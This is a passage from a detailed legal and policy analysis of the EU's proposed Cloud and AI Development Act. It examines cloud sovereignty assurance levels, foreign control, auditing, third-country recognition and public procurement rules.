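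The Commission writes in recital 48 of its proposal that the special versions providers have launched for Europe "do not address the core sovereignty issues" of foreign law and possible disruption. Yet it designed level 2 so that foreign-controlled providers can pass, and its impact assessment assumes that some will. These positions are compatible only if level 2 requires more than today's offerings provide, or if auditors will accept measures that don't completely prevent these problems.

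The text supports either a strict or a lenient reading. A strict auditor would probably recognise only a few American services, mainly those where the customer holds the encryption keys and the provider never needs to read the data. Even these would have to keep working if American software were withdrawn. A lenient auditor would emphasise that point 2.1(g) requires "necessary" measures, and accept good technical barriers, European staff and a contractual promise to refuse. The lenient reading seems more likely to prevail, because the strict one would leave the detailed rules for foreign-controlled providers with almost no use. An analyst named Maisto, quoted on longform.social, reasonably calls level 2 "more controversial" than level 1.

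Warso and Irion are therefore right that level 2 leaves room for sovereign cloud arrangements involving American hyperscalers. The University of Amsterdam, summarizing the IViR position paper, claims more cautiously that large US providers may be able to meet "many of the requirements" at the two lower levels. Neither claim means that AWS would pass today.

Lawmakers could remove much of the uncertainty by moving the words "unable to comply" from Annex III into the criteria. American-owned services would then be ineligible for many of the activities at level 2, which the Commission assumes make up about a fifth of public uses. If lawmakers want those services to remain eligible, it would be more honest to replace "prevented" with a standard the services can meet, such as encryption with keys that only the customer holds, wherever the service allows it.

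### A European owner with American software

Some European companies own and run their cloud but license the software from an American hyperscaler. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence and technology group Thales, uses Google's software, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. In December 2025 S3NS obtained the French SecNumCloud qualification, which includes tests of protection against non-EU law. This suggests that the arrangement can pass a demanding assessment, but CADA's criteria are not identical to SecNumCloud's.

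S3NS should easily meet the level 3 requirements on establishment and location. All staff involved in the service would have to be EU citizens, and Annex III extends this to people with management control of the provider.

The auditor would then examine whether Google controls S3NS. Thales's ownership strongly suggests that S3NS is a European company, but the licence also matters, because S3NS cannot easily offer the same service without it. Annex III gives "very important long-term supply agreements", coupled with structural links, as an example of a commercial relationship that could confer control. If Google also has shares or special voting rights, the auditor would have to consider them together with the licence. However, according to a note in Annex III, joint ventures between an EU company and a non-EU company "can qualify for this level". The note follows a passage about level 3,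 so the Commission evidently does not think that American participation always disqualifies a provider from that level.

Technical support is another difficulty, because at level 3 any outside company that provides it must be free of third-country control. Engineers from Google, or from a Google subsidiary in Ireland, therefore could not log in to fix a fault. S3NS would need enough expertise to run a very complex system itself. Google could presumably still send software updates, but CADA does not define the difference between supplying an update and providing support.

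For the software itself, S3NS would have to:

1. give the auditor a complete list of components and where they come from;
2. block remote features that could disrupt or tamper with the service, including during updates;
3. have the source code of security-relevant foreign components audited;
4. have a documented plan for moving to other software if Google fails or the United States imposes restrictions.

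The third requirement depends on Google's cooperation. Annex III requires that the independent auditor have the right to inspect the source code, and a licensee can grant that right only if the owner of the code agrees. An American company could therefore decide whether its European partner qualifies for level 3. It would often have a commercial reason to agree, since the partnership gives it income from contracts that it could not win alone.

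The fourth requirement is less reassuring than it appears, because replacing the software of a whole cloud platform could take years, and the customer's own programs may depend on features that no alternative has. Annex III therefore allows a replacement with minimal functionality. At an emergency dispatch centre, calls might still get through while maps and patient records are unavailable. The auditor should ask for tests of the switch as well as a written plan, but Annex II mentions only the plan.

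S3NS could plausibly reach level 3, but almost certainly not level 4, which requires a provider to show that no non-EU state or company has effective control over the design, development, maintenance and evolution of its software. Effective control includes the ability to influence what gets repaired first and whether the product continues in the long term. Google has this power over its own software, and a French owner, French staff and a good migration plan do not remove it.

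The level 4 rule could also apply more broadly than intended. European providers commonly use open source programs such as Linux and Kubernetes, whose development American companies and foundations influence heavily. Open source licences let a European provider continue with its own version if foreign developers leave, which is a good argument that nobody abroad controls the copy it uses. But those developers can still "materially influence" the original program's technical evolution, and Annex II includes such influence in its description of effective control. The criteria include a separate open source rule about blocking remote features, but do not state that it replaces the general software rule.

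Comparing S3NS with AWS shows that requiring European control makes a substantial difference to foreign access. An American court can order Amazon to obtain data from a subsidiary it owns. Google has no such authority over S3NS, which Thales runs, so it could not obtain the data unless the software gave it technical access. European ownership makes less difference to the risk of interruption, because both clouds would lose American updates if Washington banned their supply.

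The criteria may even treat this shared risk more leniently for the European company. AWS must show under point 2.1(g) that foreign disruption is prevented. A provider free of foreign control does not have to show this and can rely on the software measures, including its migration plan. However, point 2.1(g) also mentions subcontractors, which at level 2 include any third party that has a direct contract and contributes to providing the service. If Google's licence made it a subcontractor, the stricter test could apply to the European company too. The Commission could settle this by stating whether a company that only licenses software is a subcontractor.

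### Hardware outside the assessment

Annex II begins by excluding hardware from its scope, but auditors should still check that servers are in the EU and may ask for invoices and delivery records. They should also examine how the provider handles updates to firmware, the software built into a device. They do not assess who designed and made the equipment, or whether the provider could replace it.

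A cloud with European owners, staff and software could therefore reach level 4 even if all its processors came from American companies. Warso and Irion object that dependence on software and dependence on hardware are closely connected. Developers of AI programs, for example, often write them for one manufacturer's chips and software, usually Nvidia's. A migration plan that replaces the software but still depends on a supply of the same chips may not work under an American export ban.

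The exclusion also affects the assessment of AWS, whose main argument that its staff cannot read data on virtual machines depends partly on the specialised hardware in its Nitro System. An auditor would have to decide whether that barrier is reliable even though the framework puts hardware out of scope.

There are reasons to treat hardware differently, though. A chip already in a European data centre usually keeps working if its manufacturer's government bans further exports. The provider then has trouble adding capacity or replacing broken equipment, but it has some time to respond, whereas a company that runs the service could stop it overnight.

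Availability is a more fundamental problem. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organisation, argues that the cloud and AI services Europe most needs cannot realistically be completely insulated from non-EU supply chains, and names advanced chips among the obstacles. A rule allowing only European chips would leave few, if any, competitive AI services at levels 3 and 4. The argument is therefore convincing against such a rule, but not against finding out how dependent a service is on non-EU supply chains.

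The Commission addresses hardware in its proposed revisions of the Cybersecurity Act, which covers the security of hardware supply chains, and the Chips Act, which would promote European semiconductors. CADA itself would let authorities give credit for European hardware when they buy innovative cloud and AI services, but under Article 32 that credit must not decide the contract. These measures may improve supply over time, but a public body could not use them to determine whether its own provider could survive without deliveries from one country.

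Warso and Irion recommend extending the assessment to "critical hardware components and supply chains", but do not specify what providers would have to prove. A sensible version would treat hardware as level 3 already treats software, with providers listing the critical parts and their origin, identifying alternatives, and estimating how long the service could run without new deliveries. This would cost far less than a requirement to buy European hardware, and would give governments information they currently lack.

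### Customer data and AI training

From level 2 upwards, Annex II forbids the use of "data generated by using the audited service" to train or fine-tune certain AI systems. Fine-tuning means training an existing model on more data, usually for a particular purpose. The clause has two gaps, one in the data it covers and one in who operates the AI.

Annex III includes in "customer data" both data that a customer puts into a service and data produced through its use, but the training ban mentions only generated data. If a tax office uploads 10,000 old case files, the ban covers the records of who opened them and when. A provider could argue that it does not cover the files themselves, which are usually more sensitive, because the service did not generate them.

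The ban is also limited to AI systems operated by a third country or by "a legal entity established in a third-country". A company that Amazon owns in Germany or Luxembourg is established in the EU, so the clause, read literally, would allow it to train its own AI system even on generated data. The drafters wrote the criterion on control to include foreign-owned companies in the EU, but they did not use that language here. Warso and Irion make the related objection that the clause does not expressly restrict providers' own use of customer data for AI training within the EU.

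Other rules reduce the risk. Customer data must normally stay in the EU, so a provider could not send the tax office's files to the United States for training unless the office explicitly requested the transfer. If the files contain personal data, EU data protection law generally requires the provider to follow the customer's instructions. The remaining gap therefore mostly concerns training inside the EU, and it matters most for confidential information that is not personal, such as procurement plans or the layout of a water network. A model trained on such material in the EU might later be used elsewhere, even if the files never left.

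Annex III is considerably wider. It calls for contract clauses covering data "processed or generated" through the service, including logs and telemetry, which would include the uploaded case files. It also calls for clauses stating that the provider processes data only to deliver the service, and not to improve the service or a model. If auditors insisted on both, the clauses would close most of the gap.

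Auditors might not be able to fail a provider for using uploaded documents. Annex III is explicitly indicative, and its purpose is to help auditors check the criteria in Annex II. The provider could reply that it had broken no criterion. The auditor could point to Article 21, which says that auditors "shall" assess compliance on the basis of the evidence in Annex III, but a list of evidence is weak grounds for a prohibition that the criteria do not contain.

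Warso and Irion propose requiring a provider to get the public body's explicit permission before training any AI system on customer data that the audited service stores, processes or generates. The requirement would cover uploaded files and the training of the provider's own models, wherever the provider is established. Public bodies could still allow useful training, for example of a model that helps their staff search old decisions.

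Cloud providers may use machine learning to detect spam, fraud and intrusions, and these systems can improve by learning from activity across many customers. The proposed ban on training "any AI system" would require permission for this too, a drawback lawmakers should consider. A simple solution would be a standard contract clause that lets the public body approve security uses separately.

The proposed wording also refers to the "audited service", but level 1 services are not independently audited. Taken literally, the stronger ban would not protect the school documents, library records and other material at this level, where the current proposal has no rule on AI training. If the aim is to give public bodies a say over how providers use their data, the rule should be in the level 1 criteria. It would then also apply at the higher levels, because the criteria are cumulative.

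## Recognising providers, admitting third countries and supervising the system

A provider whose service meets the criteria would still need to have it recognised before public bodies could buy it. Articles 17 to 28 of the European Commission's proposal set out the procedure, which national authorities would run. Governments would have a year from CADA's entry into force to designate these authorities.

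### From application to recognition

A provider applies in the country of its main establishment, the office from which it runs its finances and operations. Only that country's authority can enforce the rules against it. Amazon would presumably apply in Germany, where the parent company of its European cloud is based, or in Luxembourg, where the company that signs the customer contracts is based.

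For level 1, the provider checks its own service, publishes a statement of conformity and takes responsibility for it. Larger providers then send the statement and their evidence to the authority for a decision. Small and medium-sized companies, roughly those with fewer than 250 staff, skip this step because their statements count automatically in every member state. This saves them money, but it means no official has looked at the evidence before a school or council buys the service. It also leaves a gap in the public register of recognised services, because the authority that recognised a service is supposed to enter it there, and no authority has recognised these.

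For levels 2 to 4, the provider chooses and pays an independent auditor. Article 20 is meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not do other related work for the provider in the year before or after the audit. The auditor also must not have audited the provider under CADA in the previous ten years.

The ten-year rule looks like a drafting mistake. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a very similar list, but it only stops auditors from serving the same company for more than ten consecutive years. CADA's version would let an auditor audit the same provider only about once per decade. Because recognition applies to individual services, a provider that added a service every year would need a new auditor each time, and few firms can audit the source code of a large cloud. But the same auditor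 may carry out the annual reviews that follow an audit, so the drafters probably did not intend providers to change auditors so often.

Once the provider has a positive audit opinion, the procedure is as follows:

1. The national authority has 60 days to assess the evidence. It can stop the clock to request more, normally for up to 30 days.
2. If satisfied, it sends a draft decision and the evidence to the other national authorities, which have 60 days to object or ask for clarification.
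3. If none does, the authority recognises the service for the whole EU.
4. If another authority objects and the first one stands by its draft, the objector can refer the dispute to the Commission, whose decision is binding.

An uncontested application would take about four months after the audit. Article 17 sets no deadline for the Commission to settle a contested one. An authority that does not respond is treated as consenting. A small country's authority is unlikely to have the staff to examine every service that the other 26 approve, so in practice the first authority's view would often be final.

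### How an auditor establishes control

Annex III, the European Commission's list of evidence, covers much more than who owns most of the shares. If the founders of a Dutch cloud company owned 70% of it and an American investment fund owned 30%, the auditor would ask for registry extracts, the shareholders' agreement, the articles of association, board minutes and a chart of the fund's owners.

The agreement gives the fund a seat on the board, first refusal if the founders sell their shares, and a veto over the annual budget. The company must disclose the right of first refusal, but that right gives the fund little power to run the business. The veto is more serious, because it lets the fund block strategic decisions. EU merger law generally treats a veto over the budget or business plan as a form of control, but not a veto that merely protects an investment, for example against liquidation.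 If auditors applied the same test, this mostly Dutch company would be under American control and could not reach level 3 or 4 unless the fund gave up its veto. The rule might therefore exclude some of the European start-ups that CADA is supposed to help.

The auditor would also read the company's loan documents and would need the same information about its subcontractors. The last item on the list is any other source of control, for which Annex III allows a declaration from the company's management that there is none. This is weak evidence, since a company with a secret side agreement would sign it too, but auditors may also use other objective sources.

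If the auditor finds foreign control, the provider must also show a record of every foreign request to provide data or disrupt the service, and of its response to each. American courts can forbid a company from disclosing that it has received a warrant. If the parent company received such an order, its European subsidiary might have nothing to record.

### After recognition

Ownership can change after an audit. In November 2025 the American company Kyndryl announced plans to buy Solvinity, the Dutch company that hosts the platform for DigiD, the Dutch login for government services. Under Article 23, a recognised provider facing such a takeover would have to notify its auditor and its national authority as soon as possible. Both would then reconsider their decisions, and the authority could withdraw recognition. The articles on recognition set no deadline for customers to leave a service that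 has lost its level, and do not specify what happens to existing contracts.

National authorities could inspect premises, demand information, order a provider to stop an infringement and impose fines. CADA leaves the size of the fines to each government, requiring only that they be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", whereas the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets common maximum fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Without a common scale, providers would have some reason to prefer a country with low penalties. Customers could also claim compensation for damage that an infringement caused them.

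Cross-border supervision is weaker after recognition than before it. If the German authority suspects that a service recognised in Luxembourg no longer qualifies, it can ask the Luxembourg authority to investigate, and Luxembourg must reply within two months. The Commission can make the same request. But if Luxembourg investigates and takes no action, Article 28 provides no further step. The Commission can make binding decisions only in disputes over new recognitions. The Commission could still take Luxembourg to court for breaching EU law, but that usually takes years.

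### Admitting a third country to level 3

A provider under non-EU control can reach level 3 only if the Commission recognises its home country as an "associated third country". The explanatory memorandum correctly places this power in Article 18, but the annexes refer to Article 19, which covers self-assessment for level 1. Lawmakers should correct the annexes, because the exception in Annex II currently depends on a decision under the wrong article.

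The third country must meet all six conditions:

- it has a relevant adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does;
- it has no measures that let it use control over a provider to obtain non-personal data in conflict with the EU's Data Act;
- it cannot compel the provider to disrupt its service or apply sanctions, unless the sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law;
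- it has no measures that impede the provider from supplying state-of-the-art technology;
- its market is open to EU cloud services;
- it gives EU providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

Recognition would only make that country's providers eligible for an audit. They would still have to meet the other level 3 criteria, including the rule that outside firms giving technical support must be free of third-country control. A Japanese-owned provider might therefore be unable to call in its parent company's engineers.

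While preparing CADA, the Commission discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. All three have adequacy decisions and seem plausible candidates for recognition, although the memorandum does not describe the talks as negotiations over it. Some in European industry support an exception of this kind. In *Cloud & AI Development Act*, the German digital industry association Bitkom says it wants openness to "trusted partners" without diluting the framework.

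The Commission would decide whether to recognise a third country by implementing act, after a vote in a committee of national governments. A qualified majority against the draft would stop it. If there were no qualified majority either way, the Commission could normally go ahead unless more than half of the governments were opposed. Four large member states could therefore block CADA in the Council but could not block a country's recognition on their own. The European Parliament could object that the Commission had exceeded its powers, but could not veto the decision. Article 18 does not require the Commission to consult the public, the national cloud authorities or data protection regulators.

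### Whether the United States could qualify

The United States has an adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, but it covers only companies that certify their compliance. Under Recital 61, the Commission should consider whether an adequacy decision is limited in this way, but the recital does not specify what the Commission should conclude if it is. Since the large American cloud companies are certified, the Commission could argue that the decision is "relevant" to them.

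The condition on non-personal data is harder to meet. Without an international agreement, the Data Act allows compliance with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate, and a court there can review objections and take EU legal interests into account. An ordinary criminal warrant under the CLOUD Act might pass, depending on how much weight American judges can give European law. Secret orders for foreign intelligence would be much less likely to pass.

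The condition on disruption and sanctions is the clearest obstacle. Read strictly, it would exclude almost every country, since nearly all governments can require their companies to apply sanctions. The exception for "legitimate" sanctions would probably cover countries whose sanctions broadly match the EU's, but it would not cover the United States. American sanctions on Cuba and Iran also bind foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and an EU regulation known as the blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with many of them. The US government can therefore oblige Amazon's German companies to follow measures that EU law specifically rejects.

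The condition on technology is less clear, but American policy on it can change quickly. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to 17 EU countries, and in May it announced it would withdraw the rule. Market access and public contracts would probably cause fewer problems, though European providers could complain about American security rules for government cloud services.

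The United States does not qualify under the proposal as written. According to the law firm William Fry, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, conceded that American firms would find the highest levels very difficult to reach while the CLOUD Act remains in force. This understates the problem, because the United States could still impose sanctions if it repealed the act.

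### Recognition after adoption

Warso and Irion object that the exception lets the Commission recognise a country after Parliament and the Council have adopted CADA. Lawmakers would vote on level 3 without knowing which countries' companies it will eventually include. The researchers want a public consultation before each recognition, and a published assessment of how the country meets each condition. Article 18 only requires the Commission to publish a list of countries.

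The history of data adequacy decisions supports them. The Commission found American data protection adequate in 2000 and again in 2016, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled both decisions, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. Before the third decision, in 2023, Parliament urged the Commission not to adopt it and the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns, but neither could stop it. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to that decision in September 2025, and the claimant appealed. The Commission may have been right the third time, but its earlier mistaken decisions remained in force for fifteen and four years.

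That history also shows that publishing an assessment is not a heavy burden. Adequacy decisions already contain long explanations of the foreign country's law, and the EU treaties require the Commission to give reasons for its legal acts. The proposed remedy would mainly ensure that the Commission dealt with every condition in public before the decision was final. Article 18 requires the Commission to act if a country no longer qualifies, but sets no schedule for checking. Lawmakers could borrow the GDPR's requirement to review adequacy decisions at least every four years.

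The Commission might also be able to remove the ban on foreign control at level 3, because the ban is among the Annex II criteria that Article 16 lets it amend. Parliament or the Council could veto an amendment within two months. Removing the ban would probably also face a legal challenge, because the EU treaties reserve a law's essential elements for lawmakers. Moving the ban into the articles of CADA would prevent the Commission from removing it this way.

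### The Commission or an independent board

Besides recognising countries, the Commission would settle disputes between national authorities, write the detailed audit rules and correct governments' risk assessments. It also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, and under CADA it would buy cloud services on behalf of public bodies. Warso and Irion argue that this concentrates too much power in one institution and exposes supervision to geopolitical pressure. They propose an independent board of national authorities to coordinate the system and keep it consistent.

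The concern about pressure is realistic. Lawfare describes CADA as "squarely aimed at" American cloud companies' position in the European market, so the US government has good reason to raise individual decisions in trade talks. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Commission had delayed a fine on Google after the EU's trade commissioner raised concerns during a tariff dispute with Washington. The pressure affected the timing but did not prevent the decision, and the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion days later.

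The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, shows how the alternative could work. Under the GDPR, too, one country's authority usually leads and the others can object to its draft. But if they cannot agree, the board decides, normally by a two-thirds majority and within two months at most. In a case about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States, the Irish authority proposed suspending the transfers without fining Meta, Facebook's owner. Other authorities objected, the board required a fine, and in 2023 Ireland imposed one of €1.2 billion. The board made enforcement against a powerful American company stricter, but the case was still slow, as the Irish inquiry had begun in 2020.

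However, there is a good case for central control. Governments spent years disagreeing over whether the EU's cloud security certificate should exclude American providers, and a board of their national authorities could easily split the same way. The Commission can settle a dispute with a single decision, which the EU courts can review. Recognising a country also involves trade and foreign policy, for which elected governments and the Commission are more accountable than technical regulators. Capacity is a weaker argument for giving the Commission control, because it plans only 25 full-time staff for all its work on CADA.

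A board would also be only as independent as its members. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence and forbids them to take instructions. Recital 59 of CADA also refers to authorities working in an "independent manner", but the binding text in Article 25 requires only that they be impartial, transparent and timely. A government could therefore designate a department of its economics ministry as its authority, and an official from that department would sit on the supposedly independent board. For the researchers' remedy to work, lawmakers would have to strengthen Article 25 as well.

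The case for letting the Commission decide is strongest for recognising countries and weakest for judging individual companies. Whether an American fund controls a Dutch provider is a question of evidence, and trade policy should not affect the answer. A board could decide such cases by majority vote within a deadline. The Commission could keep the power to recognise countries, but would have to obtain and publish the board's opinion first. The board could also rule on whether a service should keep its recognition, so that one national authority could not protect a provider by failing to act.

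## Buying a cloud service: whether an authority may demand more than the law requires

Suppose the invented city needs new office software for its schools, which is a level 1 activity, and its council wants to stop depending on an American supplier. According to the University of Amsterdam, Irion thinks CADA "could even prevent public sector organisations from consciously choosing a European alternative".

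The city could buy a European service because it was the best offer, give European bidders extra points, or reject every service below level 3. Irion's warning is much more convincing about the last option than about the other two.

### What a buyer may ask for today

A 2014 EU directive governs most large public contracts, starting at about €140,000 for central government and €216,000 for local authorities. The buyer publishes its requirements and scoring rules in advance and must apply them equally to all bidders. It can set:

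- technical specifications for the service, such as storing pupils' data in the EU and exporting files in an open format;
- selection criteria for the bidder, such as experience with schools;
- award criteria, which give points for price and quality;
- contract conditions, such as a duty to tell the city about foreign requests for data.

All of these must relate to the contract and be proportionate, but they can be demanding. In *Concordia Bus* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice allowed Helsinki to give extra points to cleaner and quieter buses, even though few companies could supply them and the city owned one of those companies.

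A city cannot reserve the contract for European-owned companies. Amazon's European cloud signs its customer contracts through a Luxembourg company, which has the same right to bid as a Dutch one. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, where it covers the contract, also forbids treating a local supplier worse because it is foreign-owned. The city therefore has to base its requirements on a risk to the service, such as foreign access to pupils' data.

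It is unsettled how far a buyer's demands may exceed what the law requires. In July 2022 a German procurement tribunal rejected a bid for hospital software because it relied on the Luxembourg subsidiary of an American cloud company. A higher court in Karlsruhe reversed the decision two months later, holding that the hospitals could trust the bidder's promise to process the data only in Germany. The hospitals therefore did not have to exclude the bid, but the court did not decide whether they could have excluded it if the tender had required protection from American law.

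Buyers can also score bids on sovereignty. In October 2025 the Commission opened a €180 million cloud tender for EU institutions that graded bids in eight areas, including legal jurisdiction and supply chains. EU institutions buy under separate rules, but the principles are similar.

### What Article 30 requires

According to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by Belgian procurement lawyers, CADA's purchasing rules would apply whatever a contract is worth, which is unusual in EU procurement law. Even a school paying €500 a year for an online quiz service would need to check that the service had level 1.

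Under Article 30(2), public bodies whose activities are not on a government's public order list "shall use" services recognised "as having a Union assurance level 1". The city could almost certainly still buy a level 3 service if its provider made the best offer. The words "at least" are missing from the provision, so a literal reading might stop the schools from using such a service, but that would make little sense because a level 3 service must meet all the level 1 criteria. The provider could also remove any doubt by obtaining level 1 recognition for the same service, which requires only a self-assessment.

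It is much less clear whether the city could reject all bids below level 3. The exceptions in Article 30 only let authorities buy a service without the required recognition, for example because a recognised one would be disproportionately expensive. They do not mention requiring a higher level. Eubelius points out that CADA does not define disproportionate cost, whereas another recent proposal, the Industrial Accelerator Act, presumes it when the cost difference exceeds 25%. The firm expects competitors to challenge authorities that use the exceptions.

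### The case for a ceiling

Warso and Irion argue that the framework risks becoming a ceiling on sovereignty requirements instead of a minimum standard. The argument depends on four premises:

1. Article 30(2) prescribes level 1 for activities outside the public order list, without adding "at least".
2. CADA provides for levels 2 to 4 only where an activity contributes to public order.
3. CADA fully harmonises the rules, so national governments and public buyers cannot add stricter ones.
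4. Without a public order reason, a buyer has no good ground for excluding a foreign-owned provider that meets level 1.

Harmonisation under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union replaces differing national rules with common ones to improve the single market. The common rules can either set a minimum or exclude stricter national rules. The cybersecurity directive NIS2 also rests on Article 114, but expressly lets member states require more. The part of CADA on assurance levels has no such clause.

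The European Commission's explanatory memorandum says that a regulation is needed to "fully harmonise the regulatory framework for cloud computing services". Recital 47 says that national approaches to sovereign services could fragment the single market, and Article 1 describes the aim as a "uniform" legal framework.

If CADA fully harmonised public buying, national governments would have very little room for stricter laws. Under Article 114, a country can ask the Commission to let it keep an existing law for reasons such as public policy or public security. To introduce a new law, it needs new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, so this exception would not help a government that wanted European software in schools.

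Full harmonisation can also restrict individual buyers. In *Medipac* (2007), a Greek hospital asked for surgical sutures with the EU's CE safety mark, then rejected a bid for sutures that had the mark because its surgeons found them unsafe. The Court ruled that the hospital could not reject the sutures directly and had to use the EU's procedure for reporting unsafe devices. A cloud provider with level 1 recognition could argue that a city must likewise accept that recognition. The comparison is imperfect because the city would announce its stricter requirement in advance, which the hospital had not done.

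### The case for a minimum

The drafters seem to have intended level 1 as a minimum. The European Commission's memorandum describes it as a "minimum requirement", and Recital 64 refers to a "minimum assurance level" and a "consistent baseline of safeguards". Eubelius also reads level 1 as a minimum. The recital carries more weight than the memorandum because the memorandum would not become part of the law.

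The wording of Article 30 also gives some support to this reading. Authorities with activities on the public order list "shall only procure" services at levels 2 to 4, but the word "only" does not appear in Article 30(2), which covers all other authorities. Recital 66 mentions assurance requirements "imposed by or on public authorities", which suggests that the drafters expected authorities to set some requirements themselves. CADA also supplements the procurement directives, so buyers should keep the freedom those directives give them unless CADA removes it.

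A common scale does not require every buyer to choose the same point on it, which weakens the harmonisation argument. A city that asked for level 2 would be using the EU's system, whereas a Dutch law that created its own fifth level or required data to stay in the Netherlands would clearly undermine that system's uniformity. The Court accepted a similar distinction in *Roche Lietuva* (2018), where it gave a Lithuanian clinic wide discretion to specify the diagnostic equipment it needed, even though EU law already harmonised the safety requirements for such equipment.

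The city could probably require level 2 for its school software. American-owned providers can qualify for that level, so no provider would be excluded because of ownership alone. The city would still have to show that the requirement was proportionate, for example by pointing to the sensitivity of pupils' records and the difficulty of replacing the software in the middle of a school year.

Requiring level 3 would be much riskier. CADA justifies excluding foreign-controlled companies at that level on public-order grounds, but the national government would already have decided that the schools' software does not affect public order. A losing American-owned bidder would cite that decision in court.

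Most of this difficulty exists already, since a city cannot exclude a company because of who owns it. CADA would make it worse because a bidder could also argue that EU lawmakers had considered foreign control and found level 1 sufficient. Irion is right that there is a risk, but "prevent" is too strong, because a buyer could still choose a European service on quality, award points for relevant protections or require level 2.

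The risk of a legal challenge could still influence buyers who would win in court. Under EU law, an authority must normally wait at least ten days before signing a large contract so that losing bidders can challenge it, and a challenge can delay the contract for months. A school department whose current licence is about to expire might ask for level 1 to avoid a challenge.

CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, makes the opposite complaint, that CADA gives national governments "carte blanche to shut out trusted global vendors". This is compatible with the researchers' criticism, because CADA gives the important choice to national governments, not individual buyers. A government can put many hospital systems at level 3, but a city has little say over software that the government left off its list. Even persuading the government would not help schools, because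 governments cannot list education.

Warso and Irion recommend allowing higher levels for activities unrelated to public order as well. Lawmakers could do this by changing Article 30(2) to require "at least" level 1 and stating that buyers may require a higher level if the service justifies it. That would remove the argument that CADA itself forbids stricter requirements. The change would help most with level 2, because the trade law objection to level 3 would remain.

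### Points for European added value

Article 32 could also help an authority choose a European supplier. When buying innovative cloud services or AI systems, authorities would have to award points for a bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI ecosystem. Bidders could earn these points by strengthening the EU's digital supply chain, using technology developed in the EU, doing innovative work that makes supply more secure, or using European hardware. The European Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

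For example, a city might buy an AI tutoring system and award bids up to 60 points for price, 45 for quality and 15 for European added value. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points. A more expensive bid gets 60 multiplied by the lowest price and divided by its own price.

| | American-owned bidder | European bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1,000,000 | €1,150,000 |
| Price points (maximum 60) | 60 | 52.2 |
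| Quality points (maximum 45) | 42 | 40 |
| European added value (maximum 15) | 3 | 14 |
| Total | 105 | 106.2 |

The European bidder wins by 1.2 points. Without the European criterion, it would lose by nearly 10 points. If its price were €1.18 million, it would lose even with the extra points. Under this formula, a full 15-point advantage could make up for a price one third higher if the two bids were equal in quality.

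Article 32 also requires that the criterion be "ancillary and not decisive". The American-owned bidder could complain that it was decisive here, since it changed the winner. Eubelius points out that even a small weighting can decide a contract, because a buyer cannot predict how close the bids will be. A sensible interpretation is that the criterion must not dominate the scoring, since there would be no reason to include a criterion that could never change the result.

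A more serious limitation is that none of the points depends on who owns the company. The American-owned bidder might earn two more points for software its engineers developed in Berlin, and would then win with 107. A European reseller of American software might score badly. Article 32 therefore rewards investment and development in Europe, which is useful industrial policy, but it does not directly reduce exposure to American law.

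The points would also not apply to many ordinary purchases, because Article 32 covers only "innovative" services, a term CADA does not define. Renewing the schools' email system would probably not count as innovative. Article 32 preserves buyers' "discretion to apply additional criteria", so they could also score exit plans or protection from foreign access. This supports the view that CADA lets buyers demand more than the law requires, but only through award criteria in this type of tender.

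### A target for smaller firms

Under Article 33, governments would have to aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. They would report their results each year and explain in their national strategies how they intend to reach the target. The European Commission suggests dividing contracts into smaller parts and introducing buyers to European start-ups.

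The target's scope is unclear. Article 33 applies it to procurement of cloud services and AI systems in general, while Recital 68 mentions only innovation procedures. The proposal also does not specify whether governments should count the number of contracts or their value. If a country gave small firms 25 contracts worth €20,000 each and large firms 75 worth €2 million each, it would meet the target by number, but small firms would receive only 0.3% of the spending.

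The proposal states no penalty for missing the target, and meeting it would not necessarily make buyers less dependent. The definition of a small company generally excludes subsidiaries of large groups, so Amazon could not qualify through a subsidiary. But a 20-person Dutch firm that resells Microsoft's services could count if the authority considered it innovative. Governments would learn more if they also recorded whose cloud the winning company uses.

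Buying research is a more direct way to support European firms. In pre-commercial procurement, an authority pays several companies to develop competing prototypes and shares the results and risks with them. The usual EU procurement rules largely exempt this work, so buyers have more freedom to require that it take place in Europe. If the city later wanted to buy the finished system for all its schools, it would normally have to hold an ordinary tender.

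### Buying through the Commission

Articles 37 to 40 would let the Commission buy cloud services, data centre services, software and AI systems for national and local authorities. It could arrange contracts that many authorities order from, or buy services itself and resell them. Eubelius describes this role as rather unique under EU procurement law.

The arrangement would begin with an agreement between the Commission and at least two member states. A city could then join even if its national government had not. Participating governments would sit on a steering committee that approves the general direction of each purchase, while the Commission would run the tender and choose the winner. A city that bought under the resulting contract would meet its own procurement obligations. Participants would pay fees to cover the Commission's costs.

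Joint purchasing could matter more than the award points or the target for smaller firms. A European provider that has to win 300 separate municipal tenders needs a large sales and legal staff, while one joint contract could give it enough predictable demand to invest. Specialist buyers would also be better at checking an exit plan than a town with one IT manager. However, the steering committee could set minimum order sizes, which might exclude some of the small authorities that need help most.

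Joint buying does not guarantee a European supplier either. CADA's purchasing rules would still apply, and no article requires the Commission to prefer European companies. A single large contract might favour the hyperscalers, because few European providers can offer every service in every country. Dividing the contract by type of service and choosing several winners for each would give smaller providers a better chance. Eubelius also doubts that one contract can easily suit a wide range of projects.

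### The Dutch plans

Irion is particularly concerned about the Netherlands, which has begun to reconsider its dependence on American providers. In January 2025 the Dutch Court of Audit reported that ministries had not assessed the risks of two thirds of their most important public cloud services. In March the lower house of parliament passed several motions on the subject, including one calling for a government cloud under Dutch control. The government published its national digitalisation strategy in July.

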